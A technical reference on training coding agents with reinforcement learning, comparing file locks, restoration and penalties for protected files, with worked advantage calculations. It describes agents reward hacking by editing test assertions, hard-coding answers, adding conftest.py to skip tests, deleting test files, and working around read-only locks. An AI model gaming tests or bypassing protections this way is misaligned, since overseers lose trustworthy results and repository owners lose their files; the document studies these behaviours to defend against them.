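# Locking protected files or penalizing edits to them when training coding agents

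## Protected files in a coding agent's training environment

A coding agent is a language model that calls tools to read files, edit them and run commands in a software repository, which holds a program's source code, tests and settings. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts a task many times, a grading program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm updates the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually comes from tests, which are short programs that run the code and check its output.

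A protected file is one that a coding agent should not change in the task at hand, such as a grading test, a generated file or a build configuration. An agent with permission to edit the code can often edit the tests too. The designer of the training environment can make protected files unwritable, or leave them writable and lower the reward when the agent changes one. There are also options in between, and the right choice depends on what the designer wants from the training.

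### How a repository becomes a task

Most tasks start from a change that programmers made to a real project. Someone reports a bug in an issue, and someone else proposes a fix in a pull request, which usually includes tests. The developers of GLM-5 collected many of these issue and pull request pairs and built executable environments from them (*GLM-5*, 2026). In *One to More, More to One*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list the parts of such a task: a repository, the revision at which the bug still occurs, a problem statement in plain language, an execution environment, and a verifier that runs the tests. They took merged pull requests with their linked issues, separated each fix from its tests, and had a language model write the problem statement. They removed statements that revealed file paths or lines of the fix.

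Much of the difficulty comes from setting up the environment, because projects differ in their tools, dependencies and test commands. The pipeline in *SWE-Hub* (2026) turns a repository snapshot into an install script, a standard test command with machine-readable output, and a container image (a stored copy of the whole prepared system). Every attempt can then start from an identical, disposable copy.

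Zhao and colleagues run the tests before and after the original programmers' fix to find out which ones are relevant to the bug. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the fix and pass after it, so they check for the requested repair. Pass-to-pass tests pass both times and check that the agent hasn't broken anything that worked. The verifier receives the agent's work as a patch, the difference between the starting and final states of the repository. The reward is 1 if the patch applies and both sets of tests pass, and 0 otherwise.

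The agent's work in between looks like ordinary programming. In the environments of *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the agent can run shell commands and edit files for up to 200 turns, and the repository's test suite runs after it submits. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical lessons from this kind of training, describes a sandbox with no network connection, so that the agent cannot fetch answers from the internet. Attempts are long, and the algorithm receives a single number at the end of each. In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 14 minutes of agent work per attempt, and the number of turns per attempt rose from about 47 to 83 over one training run.

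### Rollouts, policies and the group-relative advantage

A rollout is one complete attempt by the agent at one task, from the prompt to the final state of the repository. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Training changes those probabilities using some measure of how good a rollout was. The raw reward is a poor measure because a reward of 1 carries little information on a task the agent nearly always solves, but a lot on one it nearly always fails.

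Many current methods therefore compare rollouts of the same task with each other. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced the comparison for mathematics problems, and developers have since carried it over to coding agents. The policy produces a group of G rollouts for one task, with rewards r₁ to r_G. The group-relative advantage of rollout i is its reward minus the mean of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation:

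Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

The update makes a rollout's actions more likely if the rollout scored above its group's mean (a positive advantage) and less likely if it scored below (a negative advantage). When the reward comes only at the end, Shao and colleagues give every token of an output the same advantage, so a careful diagnosis and a careless edit in the same coding rollout are both reinforced or both discouraged.

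Implementations compute advantages differently. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides by the group size when computing the standard deviation, while others divide by one less, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate. Zhao and colleagues omit the standard deviation and compare each rollout with the mean of the others. These choices change the size of an advantage but not its sign.

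If all rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. This happens often. In one run by Du and colleagues, which used eight rollouts per task, the share of groups in which all eight succeeded or all eight failed grew from 45% in the first pass through the tasks to 51% in the last. A reward or penalty affects training only by creating differences between rollouts in the same group, so a penalty's effect depends on the other rollouts' scores as well as its size.

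### A bug, a test and an agent that can edit both

Suppose a repository contains a function that calculates how many pages a website needs to show a list of items, and a file with two tests of that function.

```
# src/pagination.py
def page_count(items, per_page):
    return items // per_page

# tests/test_pagination.py
def test_full_pages():
    assert page_count(40, 20) == 2

def test_partial_page():
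    assert page_count(41, 20) == 3
```

Python's `//` operator divides and rounds down, so 41 items at 20 per page come out as 2 pages, and the site never shows the last item. The issue reads: "The last page is missing when it is only partly full." At the start, `test_full_pages` passes and `test_partial_page` fails. The agent can write to both files, and the reward is 1 if both tests pass.

The intended fix is to round up instead of down. Adding 1 to every result would make the failing test pass but break the other one, which is why pass-to-pass tests are kept. But the agent can also open the test file and change the 3 to a 2. Both tests then pass and the agent receives a reward of 1, even though the code still leaves out the last page.

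In an example group of eight rollouts of this task, three repair the function, two change the test but not the function, and three do neither. If the grader runs whatever tests it finds, five rollouts score 1 and three score 0. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation, dividing by eight, is 0.484. Each of the five successes has an advantage of (1 − 0.625) / 0.484 = +0.77, and each failure has −1.29. The update therefore reinforces each test edit as strongly as each repair. If the grader restored the original test file before running the tests, the two rollouts that edited it would score 0 and have an advantage of −0.77.

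Changing the test here is reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the intended task. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a model developer's report, warns that training can reinforce such behaviour, raising scores without making the model better at the work. Du and colleagues recorded edits to test files at rates between 2.4 and 19.4% before they added defences.

Reward hacking only partly overlaps with what this reference calls a violation, which is a change to a protected file that the task did not authorize. The agent in the example could leave the test file alone and write `if items == 41: return 3` into the function. Both tests would pass, and locking the test file would not prevent it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found agents hard-coding answers like this and also doing stranger things, such as returning an object that counts as equal to whatever the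 test compares it with. The developers of MiMo-V2.6 repeatedly saw the agent find the published fix for the bug and build its patch from that.

Violations can also occur without reward hacking. In *EVILGENIE*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents a folder with a problem statement, a solution file, a file of test cases and a testing script, all of them editable. On 3.4% of the 145 problems with unambiguous tests, Google's Gemini CLI deleted test files after its solution had already passed, so it gained nothing from the deletion. Gabor and colleagues think the model had probably learned in training to clean up test files it had created, and they count the deletions as misaligned behaviour, separately from reward hacking. A designer who looks only for inflated scores would miss these cases, even though the repository's owner would still lose test files.

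### Five arrangements

Designers can vary whether a write to a protected file succeeds, which version of the file the grader uses, and whether the write itself is penalized. The table describes the five combinations that matter for the comparison, using an agent that leaves the pagination function broken and tries to change the 3 to a 2 in the test file.

| Arrangement | What the agent sees | What reaches the reward |
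|---|---|---|
| Open without penalty | The write succeeds, and the edited test passes | The result of the edited test, a 1 |
| Visible lock | The write fails with an error | The result of the original test, a 0; the attempt itself costs nothing |
| Restore at grading | The write succeeds, and the edited test passes whenever the agent runs it | The result of the original test, a 0, because the grader puts the original file back first; the edit itself costs nothing |
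| Open and penalized | The write succeeds, and the edited test passes | The test result, lowered because a detector found the change |
| Lock with penalized attempts | The write fails with an error | The result of the original test, lowered further because of the attempt |

The detector determines whether a rollout contains a violation. It can be a comparison of the files before and after the rollout, a classifier, or a second language model acting as a judge.

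The differences are clearer when an agent edits the test first and then repairs the function properly. If the test file is restored at grading, the agent keeps its full reward, because the original test passes and the edit isn't penalized. If the file is left open and edits are penalized, the agent loses some of that reward. The two locks differ in the same way. An agent that gets the error, gives up on editing the test file and fixes the bug earns a 1 under a visible lock, but less under a lock that penalizes attempts.

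Real training environments do not always fit one row. *Maco-RL* (2026) uses restore at grading, isolating protected test files and restoring them so that the agent's edits cannot affect the final score. Du and colleagues withhold the tests until grading and also revert any edits to test paths. Zhong and colleagues describe one of their settings as read-only, but they enforce it by reverting modified tests at scoring, so it is closer to restore at grading than to a visible lock.

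According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection grades the submitted patch for repository tasks in a separate environment, so that changes to the agent's own sandbox do not carry over directly. A judging model then examines the submissions that passed, and those it classifies as successful hacks receive zero reward. This is a mild penalty, because a detected hack scores the same as an honest failure. A designer could instead score a detected hack at −1, making it worse than an honest failure.

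The table leaves out withholding the grading tests, since an agent cannot edit a file that is not in its sandbox. But the repository still contains its own tests and settings, some of which can affect the grade. In one family of tasks with hidden tests, Reflection had to add guards that rejected unauthorized changes to the configuration that selects which tests run, and to import hooks, which are code that intervenes when a program loads its modules.

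### Two aims

The choice between these arrangements has to serve two aims. The first is a reward that measures the task. In the example, a rollout should earn a 1 only if the last page appears. Giving a 1 to an unrepaired function also corrupts the training signal for every other rollout in the group.

The other aim is restraint, which means that the agent leaves a protected file unchanged even when it could change the file and doing so would help finish the task. This matters because trained agents go on to work in repositories where the owners have locked nothing and no grader restores the files afterwards. Zhong and colleagues cite a developer whose assistant ran into failing tests and "just casually deleted my test file".

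An arrangement can serve one of these aims without the other. A lock that never fails keeps the pagination test intact whatever the agent tries, but it also means that no rollout contains a case in which the agent could have changed the file and refrained. Leaving the file open and penalizing edits makes such cases possible on every task, but if the grader runs the edited tests, the agent earns full reward for an unfixed bug each time the detector misses a violation. The first aim may be enough for a designer who knows that the agent will only ever run behind the same lock, but a designer who expects to give the agent a repository with ordinary write permissions needs both.

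## Deciding which files to protect and how the agent can tell

All five arrangements require a list of protected files, and the list changes from task to task. An agent fixing a function should leave the tests alone, but an agent fixing a faulty test has to edit that test. The designer therefore starts by listing what the agent may change in each task.

In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) wrote such a list by hand for each of 18 machine-learning research tasks. The agent may edit the files on the list, and every other file is protected, including the evaluation scripts and the data-loading code. This works when there are few tasks and someone knows each codebase well. Designers who take thousands of bugs from pull requests need a program to label the files, and it has to treat different kinds of protected file differently.

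### Three classes of protected file

**Reward-deciding files** are the tests and whatever affects how they run, such as the settings that select tests, the scripts that start them and any stored expected outputs. A program can get the test files from the verifier's list of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. To find the rest, it can record which files the test command opens and leave out the source code being tested. The protection also has to cover files that don't exist yet. For example, pytest, a common Python test runner, automatically loads any `conftest.py` file in the test folders, so an agent can change the result of a test by creating one.

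**Off-limits files** are those that the repository itself marks, and the marks have different meanings:

- A generated file is the output of a tool, and often opens with a comment such as "DO NOT EDIT". Programmers change the tool's input and run the tool again.
- A dependency lock file, such as `poetry.lock`, records the exact version of every package that the project uses. (It has nothing to do with locking a file against writes.) The package manager rewrites it when the project's requirements change.
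- Vendored code is a copy of someone else's code, usually in a folder called `vendor` or `third_party`. Local edits disappear at the next update.
- An ownership file, usually called `CODEOWNERS`, assigns people to parts of the repository. Others may propose changes there, but the owners review them.
- Continuous-integration settings tell a server which checks to run on each proposed change.

A program can find most of these files by name, folder or opening comment. Most of these marks restrict how a file changes or who approves the change, so not every match should be treated as a ban on editing. The label should record both the file's path and the permitted way to change it.

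**Files outside the task** are all the others that the work doesn't need. The usual automatic method labels the files changed in the human fix as inside the task and the rest as outside. This is the least reliable of the three labels, because another correct fix may change a different file, and programmers often include unrelated tidying in a pull request.

### Wrong labels and authorized exceptions

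Some fixes legitimately change protected files. The most common case is a new test, which many projects expect with every fix. The designer can let the agent add test files and still grade with the original ones. A harder case is an existing test that checks for the old behaviour. If a test passes before the human fix and fails after it, any correct fix will probably break it too, and the agent is right to update it. The designer can find these tests by running the original test files on the code with the human fix applied.

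Regenerated files are easier to judge. The program runs the generator on the agent's final version of the input, and if the result matches the file the agent left, the change is authorized. This check is less reliable for dependency lock files, because the package manager may choose newer versions during the check than it did during the rollout. If the sandbox has no network connection, the agent may also be unable to update the lock file properly. In that case, the designer should install the package in advance or drop the task.

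Files also change without anyone deciding to change them. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built small tasks, such as completing a function or moving it to another file, and compared each final repository with the original. They flagged any existing file that changed without a request. This happened in 21.5% of file-management tasks for one agent. They had to filter out caches first. Running the code sometimes altered text files too, so they inspected those cases by hand.

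A designer could also try to turn a project's written rules into automatic checks. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, tried this with 6,552 instructions from real projects. A language model wrote ten candidate scripts for each instruction, along with example commits that obeyed or broke it. The researchers kept a script if it handled at least two pairs of examples correctly and another script largely agreed with it. This produced an acceptable script for 4,123 instructions, but when one of the researchers read a sample of 94 scripts, only 71.3% checked what the instruction required.

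The most common mistake was treating an example in the instruction as the rule itself. For instance, an instruction not to edit generated files "such as `client.py`" could become a check on `client.py` alone. Many of the scripts also reported compliance by default, with 62.3% doing so on a commit that touched no relevant file. A check on protected files therefore needs testing on known violations as well as on clean rollouts.

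An easy way to test the labels is to check whether the human fix edits any file labeled as protected. If it does, either the label is wrong or the task needs an exception. This check can't reveal a wrong label on a file the programmer never touched, but it will find many of the missing exceptions before training starts, when they are easy to fix and haven't yet caused false alarms that penalize correct work.

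### How a limit reaches the agent

A correct label helps the agent only if something in the task reveals it. The designer can state a limit before the agent acts, either in the prompt or in an agent instruction file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which many coding tools load at the start of a session.

An agent sees a comment at the top of a file only if it reads that part of the file. An agent that opens lines 200 to 260, or runs a search-and-replace command over a whole folder, doesn't see it. A permission bit, the operating system's record of who may write to a file, shows up in a detailed folder listing or when a write fails. Git, the system that stores most repositories, records whether a file is executable but not whether it is writable. A read-only bit set in training therefore isn't copied with the repository, and the agent will rarely find one in a fresh copy of a project.

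An error on writing is the only one of the five signals that actually stops a write, but it comes last, after the agent has already tried, and it could mean either a deliberate limit or a broken setting. Without an explanation, it was a weak signal to the three models tested in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026), which compared a read-only error alone with the same error plus a written rule in `CLAUDE.md`. With the error alone, the models acted to get around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. With the rule, two of them never did, and the third did in 13.

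Most popular, active repositories have no instruction file for agents in their main folder. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, searched 22,854 of them and found an `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md` there in 26.3%. By a language model's classification, 77.8% of the projects with such instructions prohibit something and 53.7% state an exception to some rule. About three quarters of individual directives come without a reason. An agent trained only on limits in an instruction file would miss other signs of protection in most of these repositories, so training also needs tasks where a file header or a familiar file name is the only sign that a file is protected.

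### How well agents follow written rules

Voria and colleagues used their scripts to check 6,541 agent-written commits in 268 repositories against the instructions in force at the time. They could test 2,053 instructions. On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to, but they followed 54.4% of the instructions every time and never followed 37.3%. Small samples explain part of this split, since half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer. Still, among instructions that applied to at least five commits, 86.2% were either always or never followed. Because the scripts make errors, the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall split.

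In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment on 86 tasks from 10 repositories. They added one rule to the tasks' instruction files, requiring the agent to put a marker comment in every Python function it added or changed. They worded the rule in four ways, ran each version three times, and counted a session as compliant only if every such function had the marker.

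| Model | Direct order | Order with a reason | "If you change a function …" | "Never change a function without …" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Lim and Neo's results with a written rule are probably a better guide to protected files than this experiment's low figures for prohibitions. Most rules about protected files are prohibitions, but the one tested here is a double negative that requires the agent to do something extra in every function, whereas a rule against editing a file only requires it to refrain. The experiment shows that wording alone can change compliance by more than 50 percentage points, and that adding a reason raised compliance in one model and lowered it in another. An agent trained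 with a single fixed sentence may follow the rule only when it is worded that way.

Rules that get in the way of the task are harder still. Tsuchida and colleagues cite a study of open-source contribution policies in which none of four models complied when a rule required them to reject the contribution, even with the rule's exact text in the prompt. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) describes an experiment in which two lines of a one-page rules file conflicted. One asked for idempotency keys, which let a server recognize a repeated request, and the other told the agent to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents kept to the task. The fourth, Codex CLI, added the keys, and its pass rate on hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. The trial covered only 12 repositories for that agent, with one run of each, but it shows that a designer can't assume which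 of two conflicting instructions an agent will follow.

Agents can also follow a written rule too faithfully. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents with an outdated instruction file that contradicted the existing code. Only about 4% of the agents' choices matched the code, but adding one sentence raised that share to 91.4%. Without the sentence, Codex CLI rewrote working code to fit the outdated file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. A protection rule can also become outdated, for instance when a project stops generating a file and starts maintaining it by hand. The instructions for a training task should specify which source takes precedence when the prompt, the instruction file and the code conflict.

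### Penalizing a rule the agent could not know

Suppose ten training tasks give the agent a reason to loosen a version requirement in `pyproject.toml`, where a Python project lists its dependencies. In eight tasks the designer has marked the file as protected, and in the other two the correct fix requires the change. The agent can't tell from the prompt or the repository which tasks protect the file.

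If half the rollouts in every group edit the file and only the edit affects their scores, an editing rollout has an advantage of −1 in the eight tasks that protect the file and +1 in the two that need the edit. Training therefore makes the edit less likely in all ten tasks, including the two that need it. If eight tasks needed the edit and two protected the file, the agent would learn to edit it freely. Doubling the penalty would change neither result, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's size. The agent has learned how often this designer protects `pyproject.toml`, and that frequency may be different in the next repository.

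Differences between real tasks can mislead the agent about when files are protected. If most of the protected cases come from one collection of repositories, the agent can learn to recognize that collection's folder layout and avoid editing protected files only there. Its violation rate in training would fall while its behaviour in other projects stayed the same.

Suppose the eight tasks contain a written rule against changing dependencies and the two contain permission to change them. The agent can then tell the two situations apart, so the same updates can teach it to leave dependencies alone when it sees the rule and to change them when it sees the permission. It can apply this in a repository it has never seen. The designer can keep the signal from coinciding with an accidental feature of the tasks by building pairs of tasks that differ only in the permission, and by varying the wording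 and placement of the rule.

A penalty should apply only if the agent had been shown the restriction before it made the edit. A program can check whether the rule or file header appeared in the rollout record before that point. Designers who want agents to read a file's header before changing the file with a bulk command can require this in the prompt or instruction file. An agent that skips this step then breaks a rule it has seen.

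### The pagination task with its limits written down

Suppose the issue about the missing last page also asks for the page count to appear in the website's programming interface. The file `api/openapi.yaml` describes that interface, and the command `make client` generates `src/client.py` from it. The designer's list could look like this:

```
may_change:
  - src/pagination.py
  - api/openapi.yaml
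may_create:
  - tests/test_*.py
reward_deciding:
  - tests/test_pagination.py
  - "**/conftest.py"
  - pyproject.toml           # also holds the test settings
off_limits:
  - src/client.py            # exception: exact output of `make client`
  - poetry.lock
  - .github/workflows/**
outside_task: everything else
```

The agent sees an `AGENTS.md` file instead of this list. The file gives the same limits in plain words: leave existing tests, test settings, dependency files and workflow files alone, put new tests in new test files, don't add a `conftest.py`, and change `src/client.py` only by running `make client`. The labels are then as follows.

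| Change in the rollout | Label |
|---|---|
| Makes `page_count` round up | Authorized |
| Adds `tests/test_last_page.py` with a further test | Authorized; the grader ignores the new test |
| Changes the 3 to a 2 in `tests/test_pagination.py` | Violation, reward-deciding file |
| Creates `tests/conftest.py` to skip the failing test | Violation, although no such file existed before |
| Edits `api/openapi.yaml` and runs `make client` | Authorized by the exception |
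| Edits `src/client.py` by hand, so that it differs from the generator's output | Violation, off-limits file |
| Repairs a similar rounding error in `src/search.py` | Unclear; outside the task, but the agent saw no rule against it |

The designer shouldn't penalize the repair in `src/search.py` as a violation. A diff-scope term, which lowers the reward as a change grows beyond what the task needs, is a better way to handle it.

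The labels also count the human fix as a violation, because the original programmer added `test_partial_page` to the existing test file, which this list forbids. The designer can keep the limit, since the instructions in `AGENTS.md` require the agent to put new tests in new files, or compare the file test by test and authorize additions that leave the old tests unchanged.

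## What the reward teaches under each arrangement

A label affects the policy only if the arrangement uses it to make rewards differ within a group. One small group is enough to compare the five arrangements.

### The same eight rollouts under five arrangements

The pagination group has three honest passes, three honest failures and two rollouts that edit the test instead of fixing the bug. The honest passes score 1 and the honest failures score 0 under every arrangement, so only the rewards of the last two rollouts vary. The table assumes that an edit scores −1 under the open and penalized arrangement, and that each attempt loses 0.5 under the lock with penalized attempts. Under both locks, one of these two agents reads the error and then repairs the function, and the other fails.

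| Arrangement | Rewards of the two rollouts | Their advantages | Honest pass | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open without penalty | 1 and 1 | +0.77 and +0.77 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| Restore at grading | 0 and 0 | −0.77 and −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Open and penalized | −1 and −1 | −1.44 and −1.44 | +1.12 | −0.16 |
| Visible lock | 1 and 0 | +1.00 and −1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Lock with penalized attempts | 0.5 and −0.5 | +0.23 and −1.61 | +1.15 | −0.69 |

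The row for the open and penalized arrangement comes from this calculation, and the others work the same way:

```
mean = (3 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 2 × (−1)) / 8                      =  0.125
std  = √((3 × 0.875² + 3 × 0.125² + 2 × 1.125²) / 8)       =  0.781

honest pass      ( 1 − 0.125) / 0.781                      = +1.12
honest failure   ( 0 − 0.125) / 0.781                      = −0.16
test edit        (−1 − 0.125) / 0.781                      = −1.44
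```

**Open without penalty** reinforces the edit and teaches the agent less about repairs, because an honest pass stands out less when edits also score 1. If the three failing rollouts had also edited the test, all eight would have scored 1 and the agent would have learned nothing more about fixing the bug.

**Restore at grading** gives an edit without a repair the same −0.77 as an honest failure. The agent learns that editing the test doesn't replace a repair, but not that the test file is off limits. Since an edit doesn't lower the reward when the agent also repairs the function, training could leave it with a habit of rewriting or deleting tests, as long as the habit didn't interfere with the repair.

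Under **open and penalized**, the reward separates editing the tests from other kinds of failure. The edit's advantage drops to −1.44. Advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the advantage of each failed attempt that left the tests alone rises to −0.16, and the update barely discourages those attempts.

With **a visible lock**, training can make attempts to edit the test file more or less common. Here the two attempts get +1 and −1, which average zero, but the updates cancel only roughly because the attempts occur at different points in different rollouts. Over many groups, the effect depends on whether rollouts with attempts tend to pass more often than those without. If agents try to edit the test file mostly when they are stuck, those rollouts fail more often than the rest, and training makes attempts rarer. If rollouts with attempts pass more often, perhaps because persistent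 agents try everything, training makes attempts more common even though none of the edits succeed.

**Penalizing blocked attempts** shifts that average to −0.69. With a deduction of 0.5, the rollout that recovered from the error still has a small positive advantage. A deduction above two thirds would make that advantage negative, and the update would then discourage everything in the rollout, including the repair.

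The advantage of −1.44 applies to the whole rollout, including the steps where the agent reads the issue and first runs the tests. The effect on those steps mostly cancels out, because the honest passes contain similar steps with an advantage of +1.12. The edit appears only in rollouts with a negative advantage, so over many groups training mainly makes the edit less likely.

### Tasks the agent can't solve yet

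The arrangements differ more on hard tasks, where an agent has the most to gain from changing the test. Suppose that none of the eight rollouts in the group repairs the function. Six fail without editing the test, and two edit it.

| Arrangement | Test edit | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|
| Open without penalty | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Restore at grading | 0 | 0 |
| Open and penalized, edit scored at −1 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
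| Visible lock | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty or any protection, training on this group reinforces the edit more than twice as strongly as training on the mixed group did, because only the edit now earns a reward. Restoring or locking the file prevents that, but all eight rollouts then score 0, so the group has no effect on the policy. Of the four arrangements, only the penalty discourages the edit here.

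The drawback is that the six honest failures get +0.58, which makes their actions more likely even though none of them fixed anything. Some of those agents may have left the tests alone after a serious try, and others may have given up after two commands, but the update reinforces both. If many tasks are too hard for the agent, a penalty alone can teach it to do very little.

### Larger penalties

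The size of a penalty cancels out only when a group has just two different rewards. With three, a larger penalty changes more than the advantage of the edit. These are the advantages in the original mixed group as the score of an edit falls:

| Score of a test edit | Test edit | Honest failure | Honest pass | Gap between pass and failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.77 | −0.77 | +1.29 | 2.07 |
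| −1 | −1.44 | −0.16 | +1.12 | 1.28 |
| −2 | −1.61 | +0.11 | +0.96 | 0.86 |
| −10 | −1.72 | +0.47 | +0.68 | 0.22 |

Increasing the penalty from −1 to −10 adds little to the pressure against editing, which can't go beyond −1.73 when two rollouts in eight edit the test. It also shrinks the gap between a repair and an honest failure to about a sixth of its size, because the edits account for nearly all of the variation in the group and dividing by the standard deviation makes the other differences smaller. A very large penalty would teach the agent not to edit the test but almost nothing about how to fix the bug.

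Methods that don't divide by the standard deviation, such as the one Zhao and colleagues use, keep the gap between pass and failure the same whatever the penalty. But the training signal against the edit grows in proportion to the penalty, so a single false alarm from the detector can do much more damage.

### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) compares blocking forbidden actions with penalizing them, using agents trained to harvest resources in a small real-time strategy game. At each step, the agent picks a square on the map and gives an order to the unit there. It earns 1 point when a worker picks up a resource and another when the worker brings it home. Usually only two squares hold a unit that the agent can command. A randomly chosen square is one of these 12.5% of the time on the smallest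 map (4 by 4 squares) and about 0.3% of the time on the largest (24 by 24).

The blocking method was a mask. A policy network gives each action a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The mask replaces the scores of invalid actions with a huge negative number, so their probabilities become practically zero.

Huang and Ontañón illustrate how masking affects learning with an agent that initially has a 25% chance of choosing each of four actions. If the agent picks the first action and earns a reward of 1, an ordinary update changes the four actions' scores in the proportions +0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If the third action is masked, the proportions are +0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. The masked action's score gets no direct update, so the agent learns nothing about whether that action was a bad idea.

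Some agents trained with the mask and others with a penalty of 0, −0.01, −0.1 or −1 for each invalid action. After training, the masked agents were tested again without the mask. The table gives averages over four training runs.

| Map | Trained and tested with the mask | Mask removed for the test | Invalid units chosen per episode after removal | Best agent trained without a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
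| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 | 40 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 | 0.5 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 | 1.0 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 | 0.5 |

An episode lasts at most 200 steps. On the larger maps, the agents without their mask wasted most of their moves on squares with nothing to command, because they had learned how to harvest but not which squares to avoid.

On the smallest map, agents trained with a penalty of −1 chose no invalid units but earned no reward, while agents trained with a penalty of −0.01 earned the full 40 points and made almost no invalid choices. Huang and Ontañón think the large penalty discouraged exploration. An untrained agent gets most of its choices wrong, so before it has found any resources, it can learn to avoid acting.

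On the three larger maps, even the agents whose mask had been removed earned far more than any agent trained with penalties. An agent has to learn the task as well as the limits, and here the mask made the task learnable. The masks covered only the choice of units, so the agents could still order a valid unit to do something impossible.

A coding agent is better placed to learn from penalties. It starts from a language model that can already program, and protected files are a small part of what it could edit, so it will reach some rewards without incurring a penalty at every step. The failure at −1 is still a useful warning because, as in the row for −10 in the mixed group, avoiding the penalty matters so much more than doing the task that inaction becomes a good policy.

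### Why a file lock differs from a mask

A mask removes a forbidden action from the agent's choices, so the agent never learns anything from trying it. A file lock lets the agent attempt the edit and returns an error. The failed write and the error message become part of the rollout, and the algorithm updates the probability of everything the agent wrote in response. The agent can learn a great deal this way, but what it learns depends on which responses earn a reward.

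An agent that hits a locked file might learn to read the error, leave the file alone and fix the code, or it might learn to look for another way to edit the file. In Lim and Neo's sessions, the agent usually tried to get around the protection after a bare read-only error. If one of those attempts works and the test then passes, the rollout scores 1 and training reinforces the workaround. A lock that can be bypassed is therefore close to having no lock and no penalty, except that the agent takes a few more steps before the edit.

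Even a perfect lock can teach an agent a habit that leads to working code only while the lock is in place. An agent might first try to edit the test file, because failed attempts aren't penalized, and fix the function only when the write fails. This earns full reward under the lock. In an ordinary repository, the edit would succeed and the tests would pass, so no error would prompt the agent to fix the function. None of the experiments described here tests this with a coding agent, but under a visible lock no other behavior would earn more reward.

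After the mask was removed in the strategy game, the agents lost time on invalid choices, which do nothing. In a repository without a block, the forbidden action works and may be the quickest way to make a test pass. The game scores therefore measure wasted effort and are a poor guide to how much damage a coding agent might do.

An editing tool that prevents the model from generating a protected file's path would be a closer counterpart to a mask. In *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling*, Lassoued, Lier and Schwung (2026) say that agents trained with an ordinary mask still depend on it after training. They trained agents to schedule jobs on factory machines, but did not test a masked agent with the mask removed. Their statement is consistent with Huang and Ontañón's results, and with the fact that a masked action's score gets no direct update.

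### Penalties that spread to permitted actions

A penalty can also make an agent avoid an action in situations where the action is right. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this happens before the agent has reached such a situation.

In their example, an agent has to walk down a corridor and descend a staircase at the end. The action "descend" is useless in the corridor, so each update makes it less likely there. The network uses the same parameters in both places, so if it represents them similarly, these updates also make descending less likely at the staircase. By the time the agent gets there, the probability that it will descend is close to zero.

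Zabounidis and colleagues prove an upper limit on the probability that is left after T updates:

π_T(a | s\*) ≤ e^(−K_T) / n

Here a is the action, s\* is a state in which the action is valid but which the agent hasn't visited, and n is the number of actions, all equally likely at the start. K_T is the sum of the downward pushes so far. Each push grows with the learning rate, how often the agent tries the action where it is invalid, how much worse the action is than the average there, and how similar the network's representation of s\* is to those of the visited states. The proof requires the invalid action to be worse than some valid one in every visited state, and the similarity to stay positive.

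In Craftax, a game with 43 possible actions, agents trained without a mask started with about a 2.3% probability of descending at a staircase. That probability fell below 0.01% within 50 million frames and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million. It recovered only once the agents reached staircases often enough to relearn what descending was good for. For agents trained with a mask, the probability stayed between roughly 50% and 100%.

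The unmasked agents eventually closed most of the gap. With the strongest of three network designs, they finished with an average score of 43.9, compared with 45.6 for the masked agents. Their main disadvantage was that they took longer to train.

For a coding agent, the staircase could be a task that asks for an update to an outdated test when nearly every other task penalizes edits to existing tests. The ten-task example with `pyproject.toml` involved tasks that the agent couldn't tell apart, but this analysis suggests that a penalty can also spread between tasks that look different if the model represents them similarly. The penalty would most strongly discourage authorized edits that only a few tasks require.

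An agent that has learned to avoid protected files could be slow to recover under group-relative training. If it makes the necessary edit in 1 rollout out of 1,000, only about 0.8% of groups of eight rollouts contain the edit. In all the other groups, every rollout fails, and the agent gets no indication that the task needed the edit. The designer can reduce this risk by including tasks with authorized edits from the start of training instead of adding them later.

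The strength of the effect in language models is still unknown. The proof assumes that the network's representations stay fixed while only the final layer learns, and that all actions start out equally likely. Neither is true of a language model, which already responds differently to "update this test" and "do not change this test". The results from games support the general mechanism but can't be used to estimate a rate for coding agents.

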